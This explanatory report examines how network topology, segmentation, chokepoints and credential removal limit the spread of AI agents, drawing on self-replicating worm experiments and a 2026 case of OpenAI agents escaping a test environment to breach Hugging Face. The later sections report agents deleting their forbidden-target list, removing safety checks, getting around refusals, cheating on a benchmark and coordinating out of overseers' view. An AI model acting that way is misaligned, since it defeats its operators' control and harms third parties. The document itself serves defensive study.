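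Attackers already look for flaws in these barriers. In the first eight months of 2026, 14% of the flaws they exploited were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, according to Greig. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports a shift towards such equipment in 2025. Some evidence also suggests that AI finds more of the flaws that matter here. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely.

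The type of barrier also matters. Many companies run programs in containers, which are separate compartments on one machine that share its kernel. Copy Fail, a kernel flaw found in 2026, let an intruder break out of a container, as Techzine explains, which created edges between programs that might belong to different customers. Bugcrowd, a security company, says an AI system found the flaw in about an hour. The flaw didn't affect small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. An intruder inside one of those would have needed a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart.

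Some ways of removing an edge are therefore much harder to reverse than others:

| How the defender removes a link | What an intruder needs to get across anyway |
|---|---|
| Deletes a stored credential | Another credential, or a flaw in the service |
| Blocks the connection at a firewall | A flaw in the firewall, and a way into the machine behind it |
| Puts programs in separate containers | A flaw in the shared kernel |
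| Puts programs in separate virtual machines | A flaw in the hypervisor |
| Turns off the service | A flaw in something else on the machine that handles network traffic |
| Removes all network hardware | Someone to carry data or equipment across |

An intruder can't steal an administrator's password from a laptop that doesn't store one, even if it finds a flaw that gives it full control of the laptop. But the machine that would have accepted the password still runs a login service, and a flaw in that service may let the intruder in without it. Deleting the password therefore raises the number of new flaws needed for that step from zero to one. This is a big improvement when q is small but only a modest one when q is large, though it also forces the intruder to spend time looking for a flaw.

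Turning off a service removes the program that the intruder would have searched for a flaw. In Wang and colleagues' model, a machine with no network services has an infinite k. That is too optimistic if the machine is still connected, because its kernel still processes some traffic.

Physical disconnection is the only entry in the table that doesn't depend on software to keep the intruder out. Wang and colleagues see little practical value in isolating every valuable machine, since most machines are useful only because others can connect to them. Isolation can make sense for a few, such as a machine that holds backups, but people can still undo it. The Stuxnet worm, which used four zero-days, travelled on removable drives to reach industrial control equipment that had no connection to an untrusted network. Extra skill at finding flaws would have helped it only after someone brought a drive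 and plugged it in.

For machines that must stay connected, a defender can still try to lower q by putting less code at the boundary. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines. OpenAI's agents narrowed their search to the 7% that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach, which is still nearly three million lines. A simple filter with a few thousand lines would give an intruder much less to search, though it could still contain a flaw.

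## How much does guarding the chokepoints help?

Few organisations can secure every machine equally well, so many of them concentrate on chokepoints, the nodes or edges that many or all paths between two parts of a network pass through. An intruder that can change its route may be able to go around a chokepoint unless all paths pass through it.

### Busy machines and complete cuts

Graph theory offers several ways to find a chokepoint. An articulation point is a single node whose removal splits a connected network into pieces. Betweenness measures how busy a node is by counting the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. A cut is a set of nodes or edges whose removal leaves no path from one part of the network to another, and a minimum cut is the smallest such set.

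Suppose an office has 200 laptops that can all log in to a management server, which can log in to the domain controller. The laptops can also log in to an old print server, which can log in to a backup server, which can log in to the domain controller. Every shortest path from a laptop to the domain controller passes through the management server. If the defender ranks machines by betweenness on those paths, the management server comes first and the other two servers score zero. But if the defender shuts down the management server, an intruder on a laptop can still reach the domain controller through the print and backup servers, with one extra login.

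Karl Menger's 1927 theorem gives the number of nodes the defender must guard. If no edge leads directly from one node to another, the minimum number of other nodes that must be removed to separate them equals the maximum number of paths between them that share no other node. A laptop in this office has two such paths to the domain controller, so the defender must guard two nodes, the management server and either the print server or the backup server. The theorem also has a version for edges, and both versions hold for directed edges. On a flat network of 1,000 machines, separating one machine from any other requires removing 999 edges, so there are no chokepoints worth guarding.

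*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes an AI agent for security testing that ranks the steps of possible attacks by betweenness. On a graph of 48 nodes, the two highest-ranked steps both involved gaining control of the whole Windows network. Closing the intruder's first way in was easy but left parallel paths open, so hardening the highest-ranked steps would block more attacks. Betweenness is therefore a good guide to where a defender should start. But a node's score doesn't show whether a path around it remains, so it is of little use for deciding when the job is finished.

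An intruder can avoid watched machines just as it can avoid blocked ones. If the defender detects 90% of intruders on the management server and none elsewhere, an intruder that knows this will go through the print server undetected. Watching the backup server equally well would bring the detection rate back to 90% on either route. An intruder without a map may still run into a single watched machine by chance, but maps are often easy to get. *HADES* (2024) notes that Active Directory, the Windows service that manages accounts and permissions, holds the blueprint of an organisation's environment.

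The position of the alarms along each path also matters. Ngo places decoy machines so that every path to a domain administrator sets one off, and then tries to maximise the time between the first alarm and the loss of the network. In the example office, if an agent needs ten minutes for each login, an alarm on the print server gives the defender 20 minutes before the agent takes over the domain controller. An alarm on the backup server gives only ten, although either one completes the cut.

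A defender can also change which machines it monitors during an attack. Freitas and colleagues compared five ways of choosing eight machines to monitor by testing how well each predicted a simulated intruder's next moves. The most consistently successful method chose well-connected machines whose neighbours had recently raised alarms. On the smallest network, all five did about equally well. The simulations assume that the defender sees every alarm as it happens, which is optimistic for a company with no security staff on duty at night.

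### Removing access on a budget

Removing an edge in Active Directory usually means taking away somebody's access, and an administrator has to check that nobody needs it for work. Researchers have therefore studied which edges to remove when there is time for only a few.

A defender who chooses the best single change at each step can fail badly. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, give an example in which an intruder can start from any of three accounts. All three lead to the same machine, which has two routes to a domain administrator. The defender can remove two edges. Blocking only one route achieves nothing, so a defender who looks one change ahead cuts off two of the accounts and leaves the third still able to reach the administrator, although blocking both routes would have stopped all three.

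On a synthetic network of about 6,000 nodes, ten changes chosen one at a time left the intruder with a 48% chance of success, compared with 31% for the best set of ten. The two methods did equally well after four nodes were removed to get rid of loops. Choosing changes one at a time had done worse because of alternative routes, which an adaptive agent is good at finding.

Making more changes doesn't necessarily help. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, calculated an intruder's chance of reaching a domain administrator on a synthetic network of about 12,000 nodes:

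| How the defender chooses | 5 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best single change each time | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Best combination | 37.3% | 11.7% |
| At random among well-chosen combinations | 17.9% | 2.3% |

A defender choosing one change at a time got no benefit from the last five changes. The best combination of ten changes probably cut every path in most trials. Each extra step lowers the intruder's chance of success by only 5% or 20% in this model, so longer routes alone would hardly explain such a large drop.

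In the last row, the intruder knows how likely the defender is to block each edge but not which edges are actually blocked. A company might do something similar by moving its monitoring around unpredictably. But the model's intruder commits to one path and fails if it meets a block. An agent that can test a route first, or try another after a failure, would succeed more often than these figures suggest. With enough attempts, it would fail only in the trials where every path was blocked.

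Commercial tools often rank edges instead of looking for a complete cut. According to Ngo, BloodHound, a popular program for mapping Active Directory, scores each edge by how many nodes could reach the most powerful accounts through it. In the example with three accounts, both of the shared machine's routes would get the same high score, but removing only one would leave every account as dangerous as before.

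Ngo's own software shows the administrator a whole attack path, has them choose an edge to remove, and repeats this until no path is left. He tested it on a map of a real organisation with 125,444 nodes and about 1.2 million edges. The minimum cut was only eight edges, but the process took about 18.5 rounds on average because the simulated administrators often removed edges outside it. Even so, 19 decisions are manageable for a large organisation. But Ngo had to guess which machines belonged to which tier, partly from their names, so the true minimum cut could be much larger. The map also covered only a single morning, and later logins would have added new paths.

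Some connections can't be cut because people need the access. Ngo suggests putting decoys on the remaining paths to detect the intruder there rather than block it.

### Protecting the best-connected machines

Cutting the paths to a domain administrator protects one target. To limit how many machines an intruder takes over, a defender can instead protect the machines with the most connections. In models, this works far better than protecting machines at random, provided that some machines have far more connections than most.

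Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated an infection that can return to a machine after a clean-up. To stop it on a scale-free network, they had to protect only about 16% of nodes if they started with the biggest hubs. When they chose nodes at random, the infection survived in a large enough network unless they protected every node. On a network where all nodes had similar numbers of links, both methods needed about 39%. On a map of the internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a random quarter cut the infected share by less than half.

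The earlier example, in which 1% of machines have 202 links and the rest have two, shows why the gap is so large. Suppose an intruder always succeeds against an unprotected machine. A defender who protects machines at random would have to cover 99% of them to keep outbreaks small. Protecting only the hubs is enough, because about half of the ordinary machines' links lead to hubs and become useless to the intruder. An intruder that starts on an ordinary machine then ends up with about three machines on average.

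However, the protection has to be nearly perfect. If the intruder can cross even one in 200 of the links into hubs, large outbreaks become possible again, because each hub it takes over leads to about a hundred ordinary machines. Careful patching may protect a company's hubs this well against a worm with one exploit, but the company would need a much stronger barrier against an agent that keeps looking for new flaws.

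A faster infection also means that more machines need protecting. For their scale-free network, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani estimate the share as

g = e^(−2/(mλ)),

where λ is the infection rate divided by the cure rate and m is half the average number of links. With m = 3, the share is about 0.1% when λ is 0.1, 7% when it is 0.25 and 26% when it is 0.5. The formula is only approximate, and at 0.25 it gives less than half the 16% found in the simulation. The rapid rise is still bad news for a defender who sized the protection for last year's intruder.

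Defenders may not know which machines are the hubs. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham suggest picking a random machine, then protecting one of its neighbours, also chosen at random. In the example with hubs, a random machine has a 1% chance of being a hub, while a neighbour chosen this way has about a 50% chance. On scale-free networks, protecting neighbours instead of the randomly picked machines lowers the share that needs protection from nearly 100% to about 25%, even when the infection crosses every link. A company could find these neighbours in the login records of randomly chosen computers, without first mapping the whole network.

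These models treat links as running both ways, which could lead a defender to guard the wrong machines. The two machines on Powell's network that accepted the most logins gave access to almost no others, so protecting them would hardly slow an intruder. When links have directions, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues recommend concentrating on the core of nodes that can all reach one another. Protecting nodes there reduces both the chance of a large outbreak and its size.

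### Splitting the network

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues also report that splitting a network into equal parts requires protecting far fewer nodes than working down a list of the most important ones. Suppose an intruder lands on a random machine in a flat network of 1,000 and takes every machine it can reach. A perfect firewall around ten of the machines lowers the average number taken only from 1,000 to 980, while one that divides the network in half lowers it to 500. Firewalling the ten machines does little to contain the intruder, but it may still be the right choice if they hold the backups.

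Dividing the network into segments helps less if the intruder gets in at several places, as it may after sending phishing emails to everyone at a company. The table assumes that the firewalls never fail and that the intruder takes every machine in each segment it enters.

| Number of segments | Machines in each | Average loss from one random entry | Average loss from ten random entries |
|---|---|---|---|
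| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 999 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 651 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 96 |

With ten segments, one entry can reach only a tenth of the network, but ten entries still reach about two-thirds of it. This is a good argument for microsegmentation, which makes segments very small, sometimes a single machine with its own list of permitted connections. However, somebody has to maintain all the lists. If staff add broad exceptions whenever a program stops working, the network may gradually become flat again. Even one usable link per segment can be too many under the two-level formula.

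These are best cases, and good measurements would be more useful. Guan and colleagues expect that segmentation would have limited their worm, but this is still a prediction. Schroder and Park compare administrator tiers to the watertight bulkheads of a ship. The analogy is reasonable for an intruder that relies on stolen credentials, but it fits less well for an agent that can find flaws in the barriers and use them to get through.

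### Slowing new connections

A throttle slows an intruder without cutting any edges. It queues connections to machines that the computer hasn't contacted recently, and a long queue is a useful sign that a worm is scanning.

The delay a throttle causes depends on how many machines the intruder has to try for each one it takes. The Code Red worm had to try about 12,000 addresses to find a vulnerable machine. With a limit of one new machine per second, that would take over three hours. An agent with a list of machines, half of which accept a stolen password, needs two tries on average and would lose about two seconds. To delay the agent as long as it would delay the worm, the throttle would have to allow only one new machine every 100 minutes.

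Such a strict limit might suit a laptop that only uses the same few servers. But it would be unworkable for a management server that has to contact hundreds of machines every morning, and an intruder could do the most harm from that server.

Throttling at a gateway between segments has an advantage over throttling each computer, because the gateway can apply one limit to all the computers together. With separate limits of one new machine per second, an intruder with 100 computers can try 100 machines per second. However, the gateway can limit only traffic between segments.

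### Filters and sources of power

Firewalls and domain controllers are both chokepoints, but an intruder gains different things by taking them over. A firewall only filters traffic, so an intruder that takes one over still has to break into the machines behind it. An intruder that controls a domain controller can give itself access to machines even if they have no flaws to exploit.

| Chokepoint | Why others depend on it | What an intruder gains by taking it over |
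|---|---|---|
| Firewall | It blocks unwanted traffic | Paths to the machines behind it |
| Domain controller | It checks logins | Accounts that work across the network |
| Management server | It changes settings and installs programs | Control of every machine it manages |
| Update server | It supplies trusted software | A way to run programs on every customer's machines |
| Package proxy | It fetches software for machines without internet access | A path to the internet, and a chance to tamper with the software |

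*HADES* notes that Active Directory controls access to all of an organisation's resources and records how the organisation is structured. Administrator tiers can't remove this control. Schroder and Park explain that domain controllers in the top tier must be able to update credentials for machines in the lower tiers, and that an intruder that takes over the top tier can create accounts for itself in any tier. Tiers therefore don't protect the lower levels once an intruder has taken over the top one.

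The evidence for filters comes mostly from models, such as the simulations of the 2001 internet, in which filtering by the biggest providers contained only a fairly slow worm. Filters also have to cover every route between the parts of the network they are meant to separate, and an unknown flaw in one filter can reopen a route. Filters are a good way to limit the routes an agent can try, but a company shouldn't assume they will contain it.

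The strongest evidence favours reducing the power that some machines hold over others. In Dunagan and colleagues' calculations, removing selected rights and logins left few machines from which an attack could spread widely. Those changes would help even if an intruder later took over a powerful account, because the account would control less. Monitoring the routes to powerful machines, as with Powell's gatekeepers, is also worth doing, but it depends on somebody reacting in time. The update server that spread NotPetya showed how much damage can result when a powerful machine is left unguarded.

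Shared management can also cancel much of the benefit of segmentation. Suppose the network of 1,000 machines has ten equal segments and one management server that controls them all. An intruder that takes over a segment has a 10% chance of taking the server and then everything else. The average loss from one entry is 190 machines, of which 100 come from the cases where the intruder takes the server. Dividing the network into 100 segments lowers the average only to 109, because the risk to the server is still 10%. Halving that risk would then save about 50 more machines, far more than any further division could.

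A company could instead give each segment its own management server. With 50 segments and a 2% chance of losing each server in a year, the average loss is 2% of the network whether there is one shared server or 50 independent ones. Separate servers raise the chance of losing at least one segment from 2% to 64%, but they make losing the whole network at once very unlikely. One server is easier to guard well, so sharing may still be better if the extra attention makes a break-in much less likely. Separate servers limit the worst case only if they don't share passwords or flaws.

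## How far have AI agents spread in experiments?

AI agents have spread through test networks several times since 2025. The researchers were mostly testing whether an agent could break into a machine and copy itself, so they made the machines easy to reach. Their results are good evidence of what happens when topology offers no protection, but much weaker evidence of how much protection topology can give.

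### Fifteen runs on a flat network

In the most detailed test, Guan and colleagues built a worm and released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small devices such as a printer and a camera. Each run lasted seven days, with no human help. On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and launched copies of itself on 20.4. In two runs it reached a seventh generation, counting the machines that the first copy infected as generation one.

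The paper's introduction gives the share of the network that the worm exploited as 73.8%, but the worm took over 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws identified gives 73.8%. The figure of 61.8% for the share of machines that ended up running a copy is correct.

The experiment's conditions favoured the worm because the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none had antivirus software, a firewall or any other active defence running. A real network would also have included machines with no weakness the worm could use.

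On the other hand, the worm ran on a fairly weak open model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). Guan and colleagues put the worm's success rate at 44% per attempt, though their counts for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the worm had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

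Retrying made up for many of the failures, but it helped far more on some machines than on others. Three machines were compromised in every run. Two others were each compromised in only one of 15 runs, despite about 50 attempts on each across all the runs. If every attempt had a 34% chance of success, each of these two would have survived the three or four attempts per run about a quarter of the time, rather than in 14 of 15 runs. The earlier percolation example, which assumes independent retries, therefore overstates how much retrying helped here.

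All 15 runs used the same flat network layout, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, so the experiment didn't test how topology affects spread.

The network's logins did have some structure, because the intended way into five of the machines was a credential that the worm had to find on another machine. The counts for each machine show that the worm took over these five in 58 of 75 cases (77%), compared with about 68% for the rest. Needing a credential from elsewhere was evidently not much of an obstacle. The copies shared every credential they found, so only one of them had to find the right one.

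In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they had mistakenly packaged the worm with a file of administrator credentials for the whole test network. The worm found the credentials, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to shut down every copy but missed one, which still had the credentials and spread through the network a second time.

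This was a single unplanned run, but it fits what one would expect from the login graphs of real companies. It also shows a weakness in cleaning up machine by machine. Stopping the copies removed the intruder from the nodes, but the stolen credentials still worked, so the edges remained. Changing those passwords would have removed the edges.

### Where the worm got its computing power

The worm depended on the links it spread over and on links that carried its queries to a language model. The model needs a GPU with about 80 gigabytes of memory, and only five of the 33 machines were meant to have one.

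The 15 main runs only simulated these links to the model. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs for all the runs, so they kept the GPUs outside the test network and shared them between runs. Each copy passed its queries to the copy that had launched it, and so on back to the first infected machine, which passed them to the GPUs. The first machine was therefore a chokepoint, and disconnecting it would have cut every copy off from the model.

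Long chains like this are fragile. A fifth-generation copy has four machines between it and the first one. If defenders shut down a random 10% of machines, the chance that all four survive is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The researchers designed the worm to switch to another GPU machine when one fails, which would make it much harder to stop. However, the main runs couldn't show how well this works.

Sharing the GPUs may also explain why the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, taking about five days to reach half the network. Epidemic models predict that growth speeds up at the start, because every new copy can infect others. But each run had enough computing power for only about ten queries at a time, however many copies were waiting. A worm that gained GPUs as it spread might have accelerated, though one that began with a single GPU would have started more slowly.

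In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the worm administrator access to the five GPU machines, and it set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. In the main runs, the worm had taken over these machines about 86% of the time. If both rates held, one attempt on each machine would give it about three working models, which would probably be enough to keep it going without outside help.

Many company networks have no machine this powerful. The paper estimates that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, but a worm in an ordinary office may have no path to any of them. It would then have to keep a connection open to a model outside the network, and a firewall could block that connection.

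### Copying the model from server to server

A copy can avoid depending on other machines by bringing along the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, tested whether agents could break into a server, move the weights there and start a new copy that does the same to another server (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

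Earlier studies had tested parts of this process. In 2025, a team at Fudan University found that an agent could copy its model to another machine 70% of the time. The team gave the agent access to that machine from the start, so the result doesn't measure whether an agent could gain access on its own. RepliBench, a replication benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separately scores skills such as obtaining computing power and moving model weights, so it can't show how often an agent would complete the whole sequence.

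In the Palisade tests, each target ran a web application with one planted flaw and no defences. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part. The two Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model's.

| Attacking model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | 94% | 9% |
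| Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 96% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), first target | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), first target | 97% | 81% |

For most of these models, breaking in was much easier than leaving a working copy behind. The larger Qwen model usually failed after taking control, when a second agent had to find the model's files, transfer them and start the new copy. An intruder that could send its queries to a model elsewhere would skip most of this work and could spread much further. Its transmissibility would be closer to the figure in the middle column than to the one in the last column.

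The last column also gives a rough estimate of how many targets a worm of this kind would need. With a 6% success rate, a copy has to attack about 16 suitable servers to produce one new copy on average, so the worm would die out on any network where copies can reach fewer than that. With a 33% success rate, three or four are enough. The jump from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart suggests that this limit may not last long.

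Refusals were another obstacle. The larger Qwen model refused in 78% of its attempts on the third target, which would have broken most chains. But Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get around a refusal, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

In one test, the smaller Qwen model spread in a chain across four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Distance made no difference because the servers could connect over the internet.

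This chain is weak evidence of how far an agent could spread by itself. The researchers had set up each server so that the name in the instruction led to the next target, and they ended the test after the third. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have GPUs and are both reachable and possible to break into, which they did not test. Palisade also built a public simulator that, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, extrapolates what would happen if agents spread just as effectively in the real world. It therefore assumes that neither the search for targets nor network topology would make them less effective.

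### How much do the weights slow an agent down?

The weights of the larger Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them would take 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, or 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible home upload speed.

Defenders can slow an agent that has to copy its model's weights by limiting data transfers, which didn't work against older worms because they were tiny. Suppose a firewall lets each machine send at most one gigabyte a day to a machine in another segment. Most logins and office programs would still work, but transferring the weights would take about four months. The limit wouldn't slow a copy that uses a model running elsewhere, because its queries are only text.

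A limit on traffic between segments would also fail if the new machine could download the weights from the internet. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent decided by itself to download them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A defender would have to restrict such downloads as well. This is hardest at companies with many GPUs, where the worm would do best, because they move large models all the time and one more transfer wouldn't look suspicious.

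### Cheap connected devices

An agent that could run on household devices would have far more potential hosts than one that needs a data-centre GPU. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report Anthropic's tests of this idea in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They conclude that small models may be able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes within months.

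In one test, 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a model with 26 billion parameters. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. The worm that Guan and colleagues built needed hundreds of queries for each target. If an attack took 300 queries with 200-token answers, the TV boxes would need almost two days to generate them.

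Sharing a model also makes the boxes depend on one another. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) reports that the researchers compressed the models and split the work into pieces that ran on separate devices. If each of the 15 boxes holds a unique piece, the model stops whenever one box drops out. With each box available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time. Spare copies of the pieces would help, but the worm would need more boxes. A router that blocks connections between devices on the same network, as on some guest networks, would prevent this sharing.

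In another test, the model GLM-5.2 had to spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices, and it reached all eight in four of five trials. The devices accepted commands without a password, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound, according to Saxton. As in the flat-network test, the agent took nearly everything available with almost nothing blocking it. With only eight devices, the test couldn't show where a larger outbreak would stop.

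Zhou and Freeman also found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. An ordinary worm needs its author to prepare for each type in advance. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) adds that the small model's success rate rose from about 45% in early generations to 84% in later ones when agents kept notes from previous attempts. If each copy could reach two new devices and every other step succeeded, this improvement would raise the reproduction number from 0.9 to about 1.7, so the outbreak would grow instead of dying out, even if the network stayed the same.

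These tests didn't produce a complete worm. None of the models was both capable enough to complete the whole process and small enough to run on the devices it was attacking (Arntz, 2026, *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to become capable enough by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

Even then, the worm would spread slowly. Red Code estimates that preparing a device would take 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model, and 71 to 150 hours with the one that ran on the TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If defenders removed every infected device within a day, most copies would never finish setting up another.

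Households are unlikely to notice an infected TV box that quickly, but their internet providers might. In the simulations of the Code Red worm, filtering by the biggest providers could contain a slow worm, and this one would be far slower. But a provider sees only the traffic that leaves the home, so it could miss a worm moving from the TV box to the oven.

Many home routers block incoming connections by default, so a worm inside one home would need an exposed device or some other route to get into the next. This protection is only partial. Arntz recalls that Mirai, an older piece of malware, and its successors took over enough routers, security cameras and video recorders to knock other services offline.

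### Networks with more structure or some defence

Guan and colleagues cite two studies in which other researchers tested agents that move through a network without copying themselves. Agents using the Incalmo toolkit succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments, and the ARTEMIS system did better than nine out of ten professional security testers on a live company-style network. The second result is important because researchers hadn't built that network to be easy. However, beating human testers doesn't measure how much of the network an agent could have taken over.

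UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AI Learning Hub's *Anthropic's Claude Just Became the First AI to Autonomously Hack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one called "The Last Ones". This range has 32 steps, from a first look at a simulated corporate network to control of its whole Windows domain. An agent with only one try at each step would need a success rate of about 98% per step to have an even chance of finishing, while an agent that can retry would need a much lower rate.

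A range of this kind measures how far along a path an agent can get, whereas the worm experiments measure how many machines it can take. The two are related because control of the domain gives access to most of its machines. The result suggests that long chains of steps no longer keep capable agents away from the most powerful accounts. It doesn't show what would have happened if the defender had removed one of the links.

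Active defence has stopped agents in some tests. Guan and colleagues mention a July 2025 assessment in which none of 17 models completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The safeguards around the 2026 worm were also an informal test of barriers. Its creators gave it a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, but several times the worm found the list and deleted the address it was targeting. When another safety check stopped some new copies from starting, the copies that had launched them sometimes removed the check.

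Only the barriers on the host computers held. They were outside the virtual machines that the worm controlled, and they blocked all traffic that the researchers hadn't specifically allowed. A defender can likewise put a rule on a separate firewall instead of on the laptop that the rule is meant to contain. But the worm used a fairly weak model and wasn't instructed to escape, and the stronger OpenAI models described earlier did get out of their test environment.

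### The experiment that is missing

Segmentation is the obvious defence to test next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists it, along with cancelling stolen credentials, among the measures that would still break the worm's paths. The paper cites Guan and colleagues for this, but they recommend segmentation without testing it.

A direct test would release the same worm on the same 33 machines, with their flaws unchanged, and change only which machines can connect to each other. The table gives a simple prediction for comparison. It assumes that the worm does not get past the firewalls, that it still copies itself to 62% of the machines it can reach, and that the five GPU machines are placed at random.

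| Segments | Machines in each | Expected machines running a copy | Chance that the worm's segment has no GPU machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 20 | 0% |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 11% |
| 11 | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The last column shows why computing power should be part of the test. With 11 segments, the worm would usually land in one where it can't run its model, so it would stop unless it could reach a model elsewhere. Real companies tend to keep their GPU machines together, which would leave even more segments without a GPU.

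The prediction could be wrong in either direction. In a small segment, the worm would have more time for each machine and might take over nearly all of them. But it would find fewer credentials, and some machines might be impossible to enter because their passwords are in another segment.

The researchers would then need to add a few permitted connections between segments, as real networks have, and run ordinary firewall software at the boundaries. They should record whether the worm made each crossing through a permitted connection, a stolen credential or a new flaw in the firewall. In the first two cases, the defender's map of the network was right, but the network had too many links. In the third, the worm added a link that wasn't on the map.

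Repeating the test with a much stronger model would also be useful. If both models stop at the same boundaries, topology is limiting them. If the stronger one regularly gets through the firewalls, the limit depends mostly on the agent's skill at finding flaws. Some runs should also include defenders, to show whether the boundaries delay the worm long enough for somebody to stop it.

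## What happened when AI agents broke into real networks?

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but OpenAI agents met real boundaries in July 2026, when they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have since published detailed accounts of where the agents got through and where they were stopped.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI model has to turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and shared their findings through messages that OpenAI hadn't meant them to exchange, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation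 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### The route into Hugging Face

The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could connect to Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software packages and could fetch those packages from the internet. The table shows how the agents spread from there, based on OpenAI's technical report and on Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

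| Boundary | Date | Did it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between one test run and another | 8 July | No | All the runs used the same package service |
| Test environment to the internet | 8 July | No | The package service had internet access and an unknown flaw |
| Internet to a program that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service | 9 July | No | The program accepted requests from anyone |
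| That program to the rest of Modal | From 9 July | Yes | Modal keeps its customers isolated from one another |
| Internet to Hugging Face user accounts | 10 July | No | The credentials of 14 accounts were in a public dataset |
| Hugging Face's public site to its production machines | 11 July | No | The software that processes uploaded datasets had unknown flaws |
| One production machine to its cluster (a group of machines run as one system) | 11 July | No | Some accounts had very broad permissions |
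| One cluster to others | 11 July | No | One credential worked on several clusters |
| Clusters to the company's private network and source code | 11–13 July | No | The clusters stored credentials for both |
| Source code to published software | 13 July | Yes | A rule limited what the build system would run |

The agents used the program on Modal as a base, which had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters. A map of network connections would therefore have shown the clusters as out of reach. But Hugging Face's production machines process datasets that users upload, so anyone with an account could get a file onto one of them. The agents also used public datasets to get their results out. An agent can thus spread over a link that carries only data if the software reading the data has a flaw.

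OpenAI describes at least three previously unknown flaws used to get in, one in the package service and two in Hugging Face's dataset processing. Going from one production machine to control of several clusters took few if any more. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) traces nearly every later step to a valid credential or an already granted permission. By the k measure, the clusters were hardly better protected than the first machine.

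The agents spread largely because a few programs and accounts had broad permissions. One storage program could start other programs anywhere in its cluster, which the agents used to take full control of eleven servers. They also found a stored record containing 136 keys, one of which belonged to an account that had administrator rights on several clusters because of a setup error, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. With that key, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second, so dividing the machines into clusters gave little protection against an intruder who held it.

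The agents also stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens. A stolen token expires, but trackr.live points out that somebody with the signing key can keep making new ones. This works until each service stops trusting the key, which may take hours after the company replaces it. The signing key therefore gave whoever held it power over other machines, much as a domain controller does.

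Some permissions did work as intended. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells, took over a production machine and tried to read the cluster's stored secrets with the temporary credentials it found there, but was denied access. Agents running an unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, started from similar machines and got around this restriction by using a different credential to reach the secrets.

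### Fixing flaws but keeping the link

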